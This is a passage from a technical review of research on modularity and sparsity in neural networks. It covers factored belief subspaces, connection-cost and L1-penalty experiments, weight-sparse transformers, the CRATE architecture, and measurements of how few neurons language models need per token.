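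A similar experiment gave less clear results. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a three-layer transformer, 128 dimensions wide, on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks with different settings. At layer 1, projections onto a few principal directions that showed one factor clearly also separated the outputs of at least one other, and Levinson concludes that the factors shared directions. However, principal directions depend only on variance, so if two orthogonal planes have similar variance, the analysis can return directions that mix them, much as the neurons in the two-neuron example mixed a and b. Levinson's plots therefore don't rule out orthogonal factors. They also come from an earlier layer than the main measurements of Shai and colleagues.

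### Why a network with room to spare would factor

The main network had only 120 dimensions and the full joint form needs 242, so its result alone could reflect a lack of space. A wider network with 480 dimensions had room for the joint form and still used the factored one, which is evidence against that explanation. Longer sequences, of 33 and 101 tokens, also made no meaningful difference.

The factored form can also emerge without attention. Shai and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward. In a simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance. In one with 64, about 16 did. A network with 256 dimensions had enough room for the joint form, but its distribution of variance was still much closer to the factored prediction. LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, showed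 a less sharp tendency toward the factored form.

Even so, a network gains little from learning the joint form when the factors are conditionally independent, because it would have to compute hundreds of products that don't improve its predictions. Cases where the factored form makes predictions worse are a harder test.

For this test, the researchers replaced each token with a random other token with probability ε. This noise makes beliefs about the factors correlated, because an observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine. In the two-factor case, suppose p = q = 0.5 and the observer sees a token that would raise both to 0.9 if it were genuine. If the observer gives it a 50% chance of being noise, the probability that both factors are in their first state is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.25, or 0.53. Each factor alone is in its first state with probability 0.7, but multiplying these probabilities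 gives only 0.49, and the factored form can't store the difference.

Shai and colleagues tested noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. In every run, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, they ended up close to the noise-free result. At 10% and above, the network then gradually added dimensions, and more of them at higher noise levels. Even at 50%, the final spread of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

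The measure could miss some of what the network learned, since correlations between factors might occupy directions with very little variance. But the network clearly used few dimensions early and added others later, even though the extra dimensions could have improved its predictions from the start. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards factoring.

It could also reflect a more general tendency to learn simple statistics first. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* that transformers trained on natural language learn interactions among a few tokens before interactions among many. A factored belief leaves out the interactions between factors, so a network with this tendency would learn something like it before the joint form. In the noise experiment, the individual factors probably also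 account for most of the achievable improvement, in which case gradient descent would learn them first even without a preference for separate subspaces.

Even the cause of the general bias is disputed. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn whichever patterns occur disproportionately often, which in our data happen to be the simple ones. To separate the explanations, researchers could train a network on data where the correlations between factors matter more for prediction than the factors themselves. If the network still factored first, the case for a specific bias would be much stronger.

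The size of the starting weights may matter too. In their experiments with hidden Markov models, Ray and colleagues saw the cleanest low-dimensional representations when the initial weights were small. They suggest that small weights may lead training to reshape the network's features substantially, instead of making small adjustments to random ones.

### Sources that take turns

Factoring explains separate subspaces but not sparsity. All five factors were present at every token, so all five planes were always in use. A subspace can be unused most of the time only if some part of the data is usually irrelevant.

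Ray and colleagues study that situation by mixing sources that exclude each other. Each sequence came entirely from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings, and the network had to infer which. For each source, the ideal belief is the belief about its hidden state multiplied by the probability that it is the active source. As evidence builds up against a source, its triangle shrinks towards the origin, and only the other remains in use. In a trained four-layer transformer, a linear map recovered these beliefs almost perfectly (R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network).

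The resulting "sparse dense subspaces" are sparse because few are active at a time, and dense because each active one uses several dimensions. A language model trained on text as different as instruction manuals and internet arguments could plausibly have this structure. Mutually exclusive sources get their own coordinates here, whereas mutually exclusive features in the toy model of superposition shared a few dimensions. The experiment used only two small sources, which fit easily in the available space, so it doesn't show what happens with thousands.

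### From synthetic sources to language models

Like the superposition account, this one depends on an untested assumption about text. It assumes that the hidden variables of text are close to conditionally independent. The noise experiment suggests that factoring can still occur when this assumption is slightly violated, but it tested only one specific kind of violation, random token replacement.

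*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) suggests a less demanding condition. In its theoretical analysis of idealised representations with a penalty on activity, correlated variables can still get separate modules if all combinations of their extreme values occur. For example, formality and sentence length may be correlated, but very formal texts sometimes have very short sentences and very informal ones sometimes have very long ones. It is unclear whether this theory applies to language models trained without such a penalty.

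*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) extended the belief experiments to data closer to natural language. Jerpelea had a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, write 400,000 short documents. At each token, a hidden process with eight states determined which of eight directions Jerpelea pushed the model's activations along. A new 110-million-parameter transformer, trained only on the documents, learned to track that process. A linear probe accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal beliefs and identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model exactly.

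Much of this came from recognising traces of the current state in the text. A second transformer still reached 41% on the same test after being trained on documents in which the hidden variable moved between states in a different pattern. The experiment planted only one variable, so it can't show whether the network would represent two variables in separate subspaces.

Levinson looked for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Levinson grouped sparse autoencoder features whose directions lay near a common low-dimensional subspace, then kept 13 groups whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron. In five of these groups, the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of the three randomly assembled control groups. Attempts to steer the model's output distinguished the real groups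 from the controls less well. Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so these shapes are at best candidates for beliefs.

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) ran the closest test of factoring in real language models. They wrote documents of simple sentences that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. A reader could therefore keep two independent timers, one for the number of sentences since the last language switch and one for the number since the last topic switch. They ran ten pretrained models, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, on the documents and examined each model's middle layer at the end of each sentence.

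For each timer, they averaged the activations at each of three values. Three averages define a plane. They then removed that plane and trained a new linear probe on what was left:

| Timer read by the probe | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time. Removing a timer's own plane eliminated most of the information a linear probe could use, while removing the other plane eliminated almost none.

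The experiment also allows a rough version of the dimension count. Two timers with three values each have nine combinations. The representations of these combinations can vary in 8 dimensions, but only in 4 if each timer adds its own contribution regardless of the other. If a model spread the nine combinations out evenly, half of the variance between them would come from interactions between the timers. The actual share averaged 10%, and sampling noise alone would produce about 5%. So the models' representations were much closer to the factored form than to an even spread, though not perfectly factored.

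The planes weren't orthogonal, however. The smallest angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes in the same space, and each plane contained some information about the other timer. The overlap was mostly in one shared direction, and the angle between the remaining directions was 78 degrees. Both timers measure the time since a change, so a shared direction is not surprising. Still, the planes were further from orthogonal than the factored world hypothesis predicts.

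The pattern held in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no steady trend as model size increased. It was somewhat weaker in 3,000 human-written conversations, where the timers counted utterances since a certain type of remark or an expression of emotion. Across three models, removing the other timer's plane did 12.6% as much damage as removing the timer's own plane in these conversations, compared with about 3.5% in the constructed documents.

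These removals tested only what a probe could read. In the models' own predictions, all ten gave more probability to a language switch when one was due, even after Zhang and Marin-Llobet controlled for the time since the last one. To test whether the models used the language timer for this, they shifted it from one sentence since the switch to two, which should have raised the probability of another switch. But the shift had no consistent effect. Compared with an equally large shift of the topic timer, it raised the probability in five models and lowered it in the other five. The models may use information about the schedule from other tokens or layers, which the intervention didn't change, or the planes may hold information that the models don't use for this prediction.

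## Networks built or trained to be sparse

A third explanation, unlike the superposition and compression accounts, requires a network to limit its connections. If every connection carries a penalty, a network that solves several separate problems should end up with few connections between the parts that solve them. Researchers can test this directly by imposing the penalty and comparing the result with a network that developed without it.

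### A price on connections

The idea comes from biology. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested it by simulating 25,000 generations of evolution, in which better networks left more copies of themselves, with random changes. Each network received eight pixels and had to output whether the left and right halves both contained a target pattern. Some runs selected only for correct answers, while others also selected for short wiring.

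Networks evolved with a wiring penalty scored 0.42 on Q, the standard measure of modularity, and those evolved without it scored 0.18. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. Networks with perfect scores existed at many levels of modularity, so selecting only for correct answers did not favor separating the two halves, but the perfect networks with the lowest wiring penalty were modular.

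The connection cost also raised Q, though by less, on a problem that can't be split into halves because it requires information from all eight pixels. So the cost can produce clustered wiring even when the problem has no separate functions. More convincingly, 39% of the runs with the cost produced one node that answered the left-hand question perfectly and another that did the same for the right-hand question, while no run without the cost produced both. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found that a connection cost also led to modules nested inside larger modules.

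In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) had already obtained modules without any such cost by repeatedly switching the goal. Each new goal combined the same subgoals in a different way, as when "left and right" becomes "left or right". According to a summary in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, the networks evolved a module for each subgoal, and evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules when the goal changed. Under a constant goal, even networks that started out modular soon gained connections that improved their performance and made them less modular. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

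The nearest equivalent in language models is the variety of their training text, since predicting different passages requires different combinations of the same skills. But training usually mixes many kinds of text at every step, so the overall goal hardly changes.

### Five calculations in one network

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested the effect of sparsity in networks trained by gradient descent. Their main network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. It had to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), and gave the last seven bits of each answer through a separate set of seven outputs. The researchers minimised

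(average squared error over the five rules) + l × (sum over weight matrices of the average |w|).

The second term is an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights w. It pushes each weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight becomes, so weights that contribute little end up at or very near zero. The penalty strength l is zero in the control networks.

To find out which weights served which rule, the researchers set each of the 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured the average squared change in each rule's outputs. They also used a cheaper estimate, called Taylor sensitivity. Removing a weight w changes an output by roughly w times the output's slope with respect to w, so the estimated score is

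w² × (average squared slope of the rule's outputs).

For each rule, they kept the highest-scoring quarter of the weights in each matrix, except any with a negligible effect. They then set all the other weights to zero at once and compared the remaining subnetwork's accuracy with the full network's.

The subnetworks kept much of their accuracy on their own rule and did worse on the omitted ones. This pattern held for both scoring methods, for two other sets of tasks (logical operations and arithmetic on images of handwritten digits), and for a tiny two-block transformer.

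The poor results on omitted rules are much weaker evidence of modularity than they seem. A weight that leads directly into the multiplication outputs can't affect the addition outputs, so it scores zero for addition and the procedure always removes it from the addition subnetwork. Without these weights, the multiplication outputs are constant, so even a network with thoroughly mixed hidden layers would show a similar drop in performance.

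The comparison with the control networks is more informative. Without the penalty, keeping about a quarter of the weights only partly preserved the networks' rule. At l = 1, keeping a similar share preserved it much better, and at l = 5, a far smaller share did almost as well as the full network.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian also measured how far each weight's importance was concentrated on one rule. Their score is 0 for a weight that matters equally to all five rules, 0.375 for one that matters equally to two, and 1 for one that matters to a single rule. In the last of the three hidden-layer weight matrices, the median score at the end of training was 0.277 without the penalty, 0.481 at l = 1 and 0.883 at l = 5. The first matrix remained much less specialised. This is good evidence that the penalty made the later hidden layers more modular at the level of individual weights, while the early layers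 were still shared between rules.

The paper offers a partial explanation for this difference between layers. It proves that, in a linear approximation of the network, an L1 penalty can pick out exactly the weights a task needs if the useful inputs are not too strongly correlated with the useless ones. Later layers may come closer to meeting this condition because they may make the features of different tasks easier to tell apart. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds such a solution in a real network.

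In a final experiment, the researchers chained the subnetworks without retraining, feeding the addition subnetwork's answer into the multiplication subnetwork to calculate a(a + b). At l = 5 and l = 10, this matched or beat the full network. Chaining also worked without the penalty, though the subnetworks were larger. Chaining shows that each subnetwork still computes its own rule, but the subnetworks of a mixed network could do that too.

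### Language models with few connections

A language model has no separate outputs for separate tasks, so it is a harder test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense models and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also zeroed about three quarters of the activations at many points in the network.

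A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, but almost all of its weights are nonzero, so it is not weight-sparse in this sense.

The limit should discourage the model from spreading a concept over many neurons or coordinates. If the information "this string began with a double quote" were spread over hundreds of coordinates of the residual stream, a neuron would need hundreds of weights to read it properly. Each neuron has only a few weights, so the information is easier to read if it is kept in one coordinate. The coordinates of the residual stream normally have no special status, but they do here, because rotating the stream would turn matrices with few nonzero weights into full ones. The constraint therefore favours modularity in individual units, even if a dense model would have the same modularity only after a rotation.

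Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quote to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average values. The circuits in sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Freezing only the circuit severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

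The circuit for closing strings had only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detected quotes of either type, and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The copied signal determined which quote the model predicted.

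However, a compact circuit isn't necessarily a module. The main components of the string circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task used only nine of them. Some of the nodes also responded to other things in the training data. Deleting the circuit might therefore harm the model's other abilities.

Gao and colleagues found some signs that dense models compute in ways similar to their sparse model. The sparse model's circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal from open brackets over the whole context, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model get the nesting depth wrong. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

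To compare sparse and dense models more directly, researchers trained sparse models together with linear maps to and from the activations of an existing dense model. When they changed the coordinate that represented quote type (single or double) in a sparse model and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quote. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore has a direction that influences which quote it produces. But the sparse models were trained to match the dense one, so the result doesn't show that the dense model stores this information separately from other information.

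The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model.

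*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role of their own, far more than in dense models.

### A transformer derived from compression

Limiting a network's connections shapes its activations only indirectly. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) instead chose an arrangement of activations and derived an architecture from it. In that arrangement, the token vectors lie on a set of low-dimensional, nearly orthogonal subspaces, and each vector has few nonzero entries.

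Their starting point is the coding rate, an estimate of how much information it takes to store a set of vectors to a precision of ε. For N token vectors with d entries each, which form the columns of a matrix Z, it is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(Nε²)) ZZᵀ).

If the vectors have variance vᵢ along their i-th principal direction, the rate equals half the sum of log(1 + dvᵢ/ε²). Spreading the same total variance over more directions therefore raises the rate. With d/ε² = 100, a variance of 2 along one direction gives a rate of 2.65, while a variance of 1 along each of two directions gives 4.62.

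The full objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀.

Here Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto each of K subspaces, and ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z. The first term rewards variety among the tokens, which stops them from collapsing to a single point. The second rewards compactness within the subspaces, and the third sparsity.

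The third term, which rewards sparsity, can distinguish sets of tokens that have identical coding rates. For example, four tokens at (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2) each lie on one coordinate axis, while four tokens at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) each have a component along both. Both sets have a variance of 1 along each axis and no correlation, so their coding rates are the same, and only the sparsity term favours the first set. Yu and colleagues point out that rotating the tokens and subspaces together leaves the rate reduction unchanged, so they added the sparsity term to align the subspaces with the coordinate axes. The sparsity term therefore makes the objective depend on individual units as well as subspaces.

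Each layer of their network, called CRATE, takes two steps towards this objective. The attention step comes from gradient descent on Rᶜ. The exact gradient contains a matrix inverse, which Yu and colleagues replace with a measure of similarity between tokens. Up to a constant, the step becomes

Y = Z + Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)),

where the columns of Uₖ span subspace k. Each token moves towards a weighted average of similar tokens within each subspace. This is a form of attention with one head per subspace, except that a standard head has three separate matrices for deciding where to look and what to copy, and this one uses Uₖ for all three.

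The MLP step looks for a sparse code Z′ that satisfies DZ′ ≈ Y, where D is a learned, nearly orthogonal matrix. Because D is nearly orthogonal, the change of code leaves R almost unchanged. One step of a standard algorithm for sparse coding gives

Z′ = ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ).

Subtracting ηλ pushes small entries below zero, and ReLU then removes them.

Yu and colleagues tested the design on images, using image patches as tokens, and trained it with an ordinary classification loss. The objective determined the form of the layers but was not part of the loss. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a version with 22.8 million parameters reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer of similar size. Both Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries fell in most layers of the trained networks, and training made these decreases larger. *Principles and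 Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that presents the same architecture, also reports that each layer lowers both measures.

*An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) identifies a mistake in how CRATE's architecture was derived from its theory. In one dimension, for example, the gradient of ½ log(1 + x²) is x/(1 + x²), or approximately x − x³ for small x. At x = 0.5, a correct descent step of size 0.1 shrinks x to 0.46. CRATE's attention step in effect keeps only the −x³ term, so a step of the same size increases x to 0.5125. In a test with only attention steps and random subspaces, Rᶜ rose at every layer, although the designers intended it to fall.

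Hu and colleagues measured the whole objective in complete 12-layer networks, with their MLP steps, on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Before training, the objective improved through about the first nine layers and then worsened. They suspect that the ReLU in the MLP step compensates for the faulty attention step. But as training went on, the objective got worse at almost every layer.

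This seems to contradict the finding that training helps the layers optimise their objective, but the two groups measured different things on different data sets. Yu and colleagues tracked Rᶜ and the number of nonzero entries separately, while Hu and colleagues combined them with R. Two of the three terms can improve while the objective as a whole gets worse. Still, the later results make it hard to claim that trained CRATE layers reliably optimise sparse rate reduction.

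The version closest to the theory also wasn't the most accurate. On CIFAR-10, the network that followed the published derivation reached 76.9%. Reversing the sign of the attention step, so that it actually reduces Rᶜ, raised this to 81.5%. The original implementation, which replaces part of the attention step with a freely learned matrix, reached 86.7%. The objective may still be useful, because among networks of the same width, those that scored better on it tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. Adding it to the training loss also improved accuracy slightly. Hu and colleagues caution that their measure isn't properly defined for standard transformers, so it can't easily be used to test whether an ordinary language model optimizes the same objective.

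### The pressure in ordinary training

Ordinary language-model training usually includes weight decay, which works much like a penalty on squared weights (an L2 penalty). This has a different effect from a penalty on the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty). In the two-neuron network that carries a and b, the network needs two weights of size 1 if each neuron carries one quantity. If the neurons carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, it needs four weights of size 0.71. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, so an L2 penalty is the same for both. The absolute values add up to 2 in the first case and 2.83 in the second, so an L1 penalty favours using a separate neuron for each quantity.

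The results of Shi, Ouyang and Qian fit this. At l = 5, an L2 penalty left larger subnetworks than an L1 penalty. These subnetworks preserved their own rules less well, and importance in the later layers was less concentrated on single rules. The same l doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. But rotation doesn't change an L2 penalty, so there is little reason to expect a stronger one to align modules with individual neurons, though it could still allow modules in rotated subspaces.

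The usual training loss doesn't penalize connections, whereas a brain's wiring uses material and energy. The large amount of compute that weight-sparse transformers need suggests that a model can predict text better by using many of its connections. Trained models often have sparse activations even without a penalty on activity, but sparse activations don't require sparse weights.

Imposing sparsity can therefore produce more specialised weights and smaller circuits, at least in small networks, but this is not evidence that ordinary training also pushes networks towards sparsity. If standard language models have modules, a penalty on connections is probably not the cause, unless another part of training has a similar effect.

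## How few neurons a model needs for each token

Ordinary training can leave most of a model's neurons inactive on any given token, even though it doesn't penalise activity. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured this in transformers that use ReLU, where an inactive neuron has a value of exactly zero. Their main language model was T5-Base, which learns to fill in missing stretches of web text. Each of its 24 MLP blocks has 3,072 neurons. Before training, about 50% of them were active on a given token. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per block, and ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest block to 12.0% in the densest.

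The average number of active neurons could be low because a small group always fires and the rest never do. Li and colleagues checked this on about 410,000 tokens. In the first block, a few neurons were active on about half the tokens, 93.5% were active on less than a tenth of them, and every neuron fired at least once. Different tokens therefore activate different neurons. A division of labour between neurons would require this pattern, but many arrangements without one would also produce it.

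Larger models had a smaller percentage of their neurons active. In a 32-layer version of T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, which didn't happen in any layer of the shallower versions. When Li and colleagues widened the MLP blocks instead of adding layers, the percentage of active neurons fell but the number of active neurons rose.

### Sparsity from random data

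The sparsity does not seem to come mainly from compact structure in text and images, which a network could capture with a few well-chosen neurons at a time. Li and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, first by giving the images random labels and then by replacing the images with random pixels. In both tests, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active. They also tried an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the network never saw an image twice and couldn't memorise the labels. In some middle layers, the share of active neurons then rose to between 10% and 20%, still far below the 50% at the start.

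A network trained on noise has no grammar or arithmetic to separate into modules, but most of its neurons are still inactive. This weakens the link between sparse neurons and modules.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the first steps of training. Suppose the network's output is the sum of aⱼvⱼ over all neurons j, where aⱼ is a neuron's activation and vⱼ is the vector it adds, and suppose the loss is half the squared distance between this output and a target y. For an active neuron i, the slope of the loss with respect to aᵢ is

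vᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y).

At the start of training, the vectors are random with mean zero, and they are independent of each other and of the target. On average, every term is therefore zero except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive, so gradient descent lowers aᵢ. This reduces the error because each active neuron initially adds a random vector to the answer.

The proof covers only the last block at the very start of training, because the vectors soon start to depend on the targets. In practice, the share of active neurons kept falling for a while and then levelled off. The proof explains why neurons initially tend to become inactive, but not which ones stay active or what they do.

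Leaving most neurons inactive doesn't seem to hurt performance much. Li and colleagues also trained versions of T5 that could use only the 64 most active neurons in each block, and these performed almost as well as normal ones.

### Neurons that are never quite zero

The gated blocks in most current language models compute

W_d((W_u h) ⊙ SiLU(W_g h)), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU is close to ReLU for large inputs, with a value of 4.97 at z = 5. But at z = −5 it is −0.03, where ReLU would be exactly zero. The other projection then multiplies this small number and may make it larger. A gated neuron is therefore almost never exactly zero, and it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of the other projection.

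Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead measured how many activations they could remove before performance suffered. They kept just enough of the largest activations for their absolute values to add up to a fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if five neurons have absolute values of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then p = 0.9 keeps the first two and zeroes the other three, for a sparsity of 60%. A model's "critical sparsity" is the highest sparsity at which it keeps 99% of its original accuracy.

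They applied this to Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on nine standard tests. Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, though size alone didn't determine how much, and tolerance varied a lot between tests. In LLaDA-8B, for example, critical sparsity averaged 68% over ten tests, but ranged from 51% on a test of ambiguous pronouns to 83% on one of physical common sense. LLaDA-8B refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture but writes token by token, tolerated less sparsity.

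By this standard, an 8-billion-parameter model needs at least about a third of its neurons, compared with 2.7% active in T5-Base. The two figures measure different things, since the T5-Base figure counts neurons with nonzero activations, while the other counts neurons that remain after applying a particular removal rule. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their sparsity estimate as a lower bound because a rule tuned to each layer might remove more neurons.

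The fraction of neurons a model needs also depends on which neurons are counted in the total, especially in mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts in each layer for a given token, so the router excludes 94% of the expert neurons before any weak activations are considered. Within the chosen experts, Szatkowski and colleagues found about as much sparsity as in dense models, and much more in some experts.

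They also estimated how many directions the activations spread over, as a share of the available dimensions. This share fell as models grew. It was about as small for the gate values as for the final neuron values, even though the model tolerated much less sparsity in the gates. Using few dimensions and using few neurons are therefore separate properties in real models as well as in principle.

### Harder inputs

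The input also affects how concentrated a model's activity is. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* describes this in the last vector of the residual stream, just before the model makes its prediction. The main measure is the share of the vector's squared length that comes from its largest 5% or 10% of coordinates. In Qwen2.5 models, this share rose with the difficulty of maths problems, the number of wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and the length of the context. When a passage contradicted what the model had learned, the share from the largest 5% of coordinates rose by about 6 percentage points. The effect was much weaker and less consistent in the middle layers.

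To see how the pattern develops, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts. In the largest model, the top 5% of coordinates accounted for about 27.5% of the squared length at the start, 31.8% after 1,300 steps and 27.8% after 5,000. They interpret this as an early phase in which the model picks out a few useful features and a later phase in which it spreads familiar material over more of them. Unfamiliar material is spread less in the later phase, but the gap between memorised facts and difficult new combinations was only about half a percentage point.

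The best-learned inputs had the densest representations here, which is evidence against treating sparsity as a sign of skill. The finding doesn't mean that unfamiliar text needs fewer neurons, because the measure uses residual stream coordinates rather than MLP neurons. Rotating the residual stream would also change the measure without changing the model's behaviour.

### A smaller share of many more neurons

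Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire tested how many neurons the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs for each token (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). In each layer, for each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. Removing this 92.2% of the activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that increase would mean the correct next token gets about 6% less probability on average.

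*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the result holds for other models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and looked for the smallest share of neurons that would stay within that limit. The 23 open models tested had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many.

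| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Li and colleagues had seen the same combination when they widened T5. Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, and the number is probably more important for anyone who wants to explain a prediction. Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron, explaining a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take at least 286,000 lines.

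Some of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller absolute amount, which makes the test stricter for them. The counts also add up neurons over all layers, and larger models usually have more layers. inneratom-ai attributes most of the increase between two mixture-of-experts Granite models to the extra layers.

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. This would fit a shared expert with 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit, which is still sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models.

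The router may also make expert neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends an expert only numbers, every neuron in that expert will appear to respond only to numbers, even if it would have responded to many other things. To test this, inneratom-ai ignored the router's choices in two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method. The neurons looked almost as selective within these clusters, so much of their apparent specialisation came from how the tokens were grouped. inneratom-ai hasn't run this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may differ there.

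*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) trained classifiers that could read only a few neurons at a time, and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The gap was wider when routing was sparser. The router complicates this comparison, because a neuron can identify a concept more easily if the router has already removed most of the alternatives. This sorting and the neurons' specialisation may both contribute to the gap, and both would increase as routing becomes sparser.

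### One job or several

None of these counts shows what the active neurons do. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Tigges's colleague Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Much of the essay is about InceptionV1, an early image classifier that provided the standard examples of polysemantic neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

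Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% of the new network's. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller networks were more general. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger network had several for different kinds. From the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, one would instead expect unrelated features to share neurons when space is short.

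By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another image model, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this to its architecture too. But even if neurons have good interpretations, something else may have better ones.

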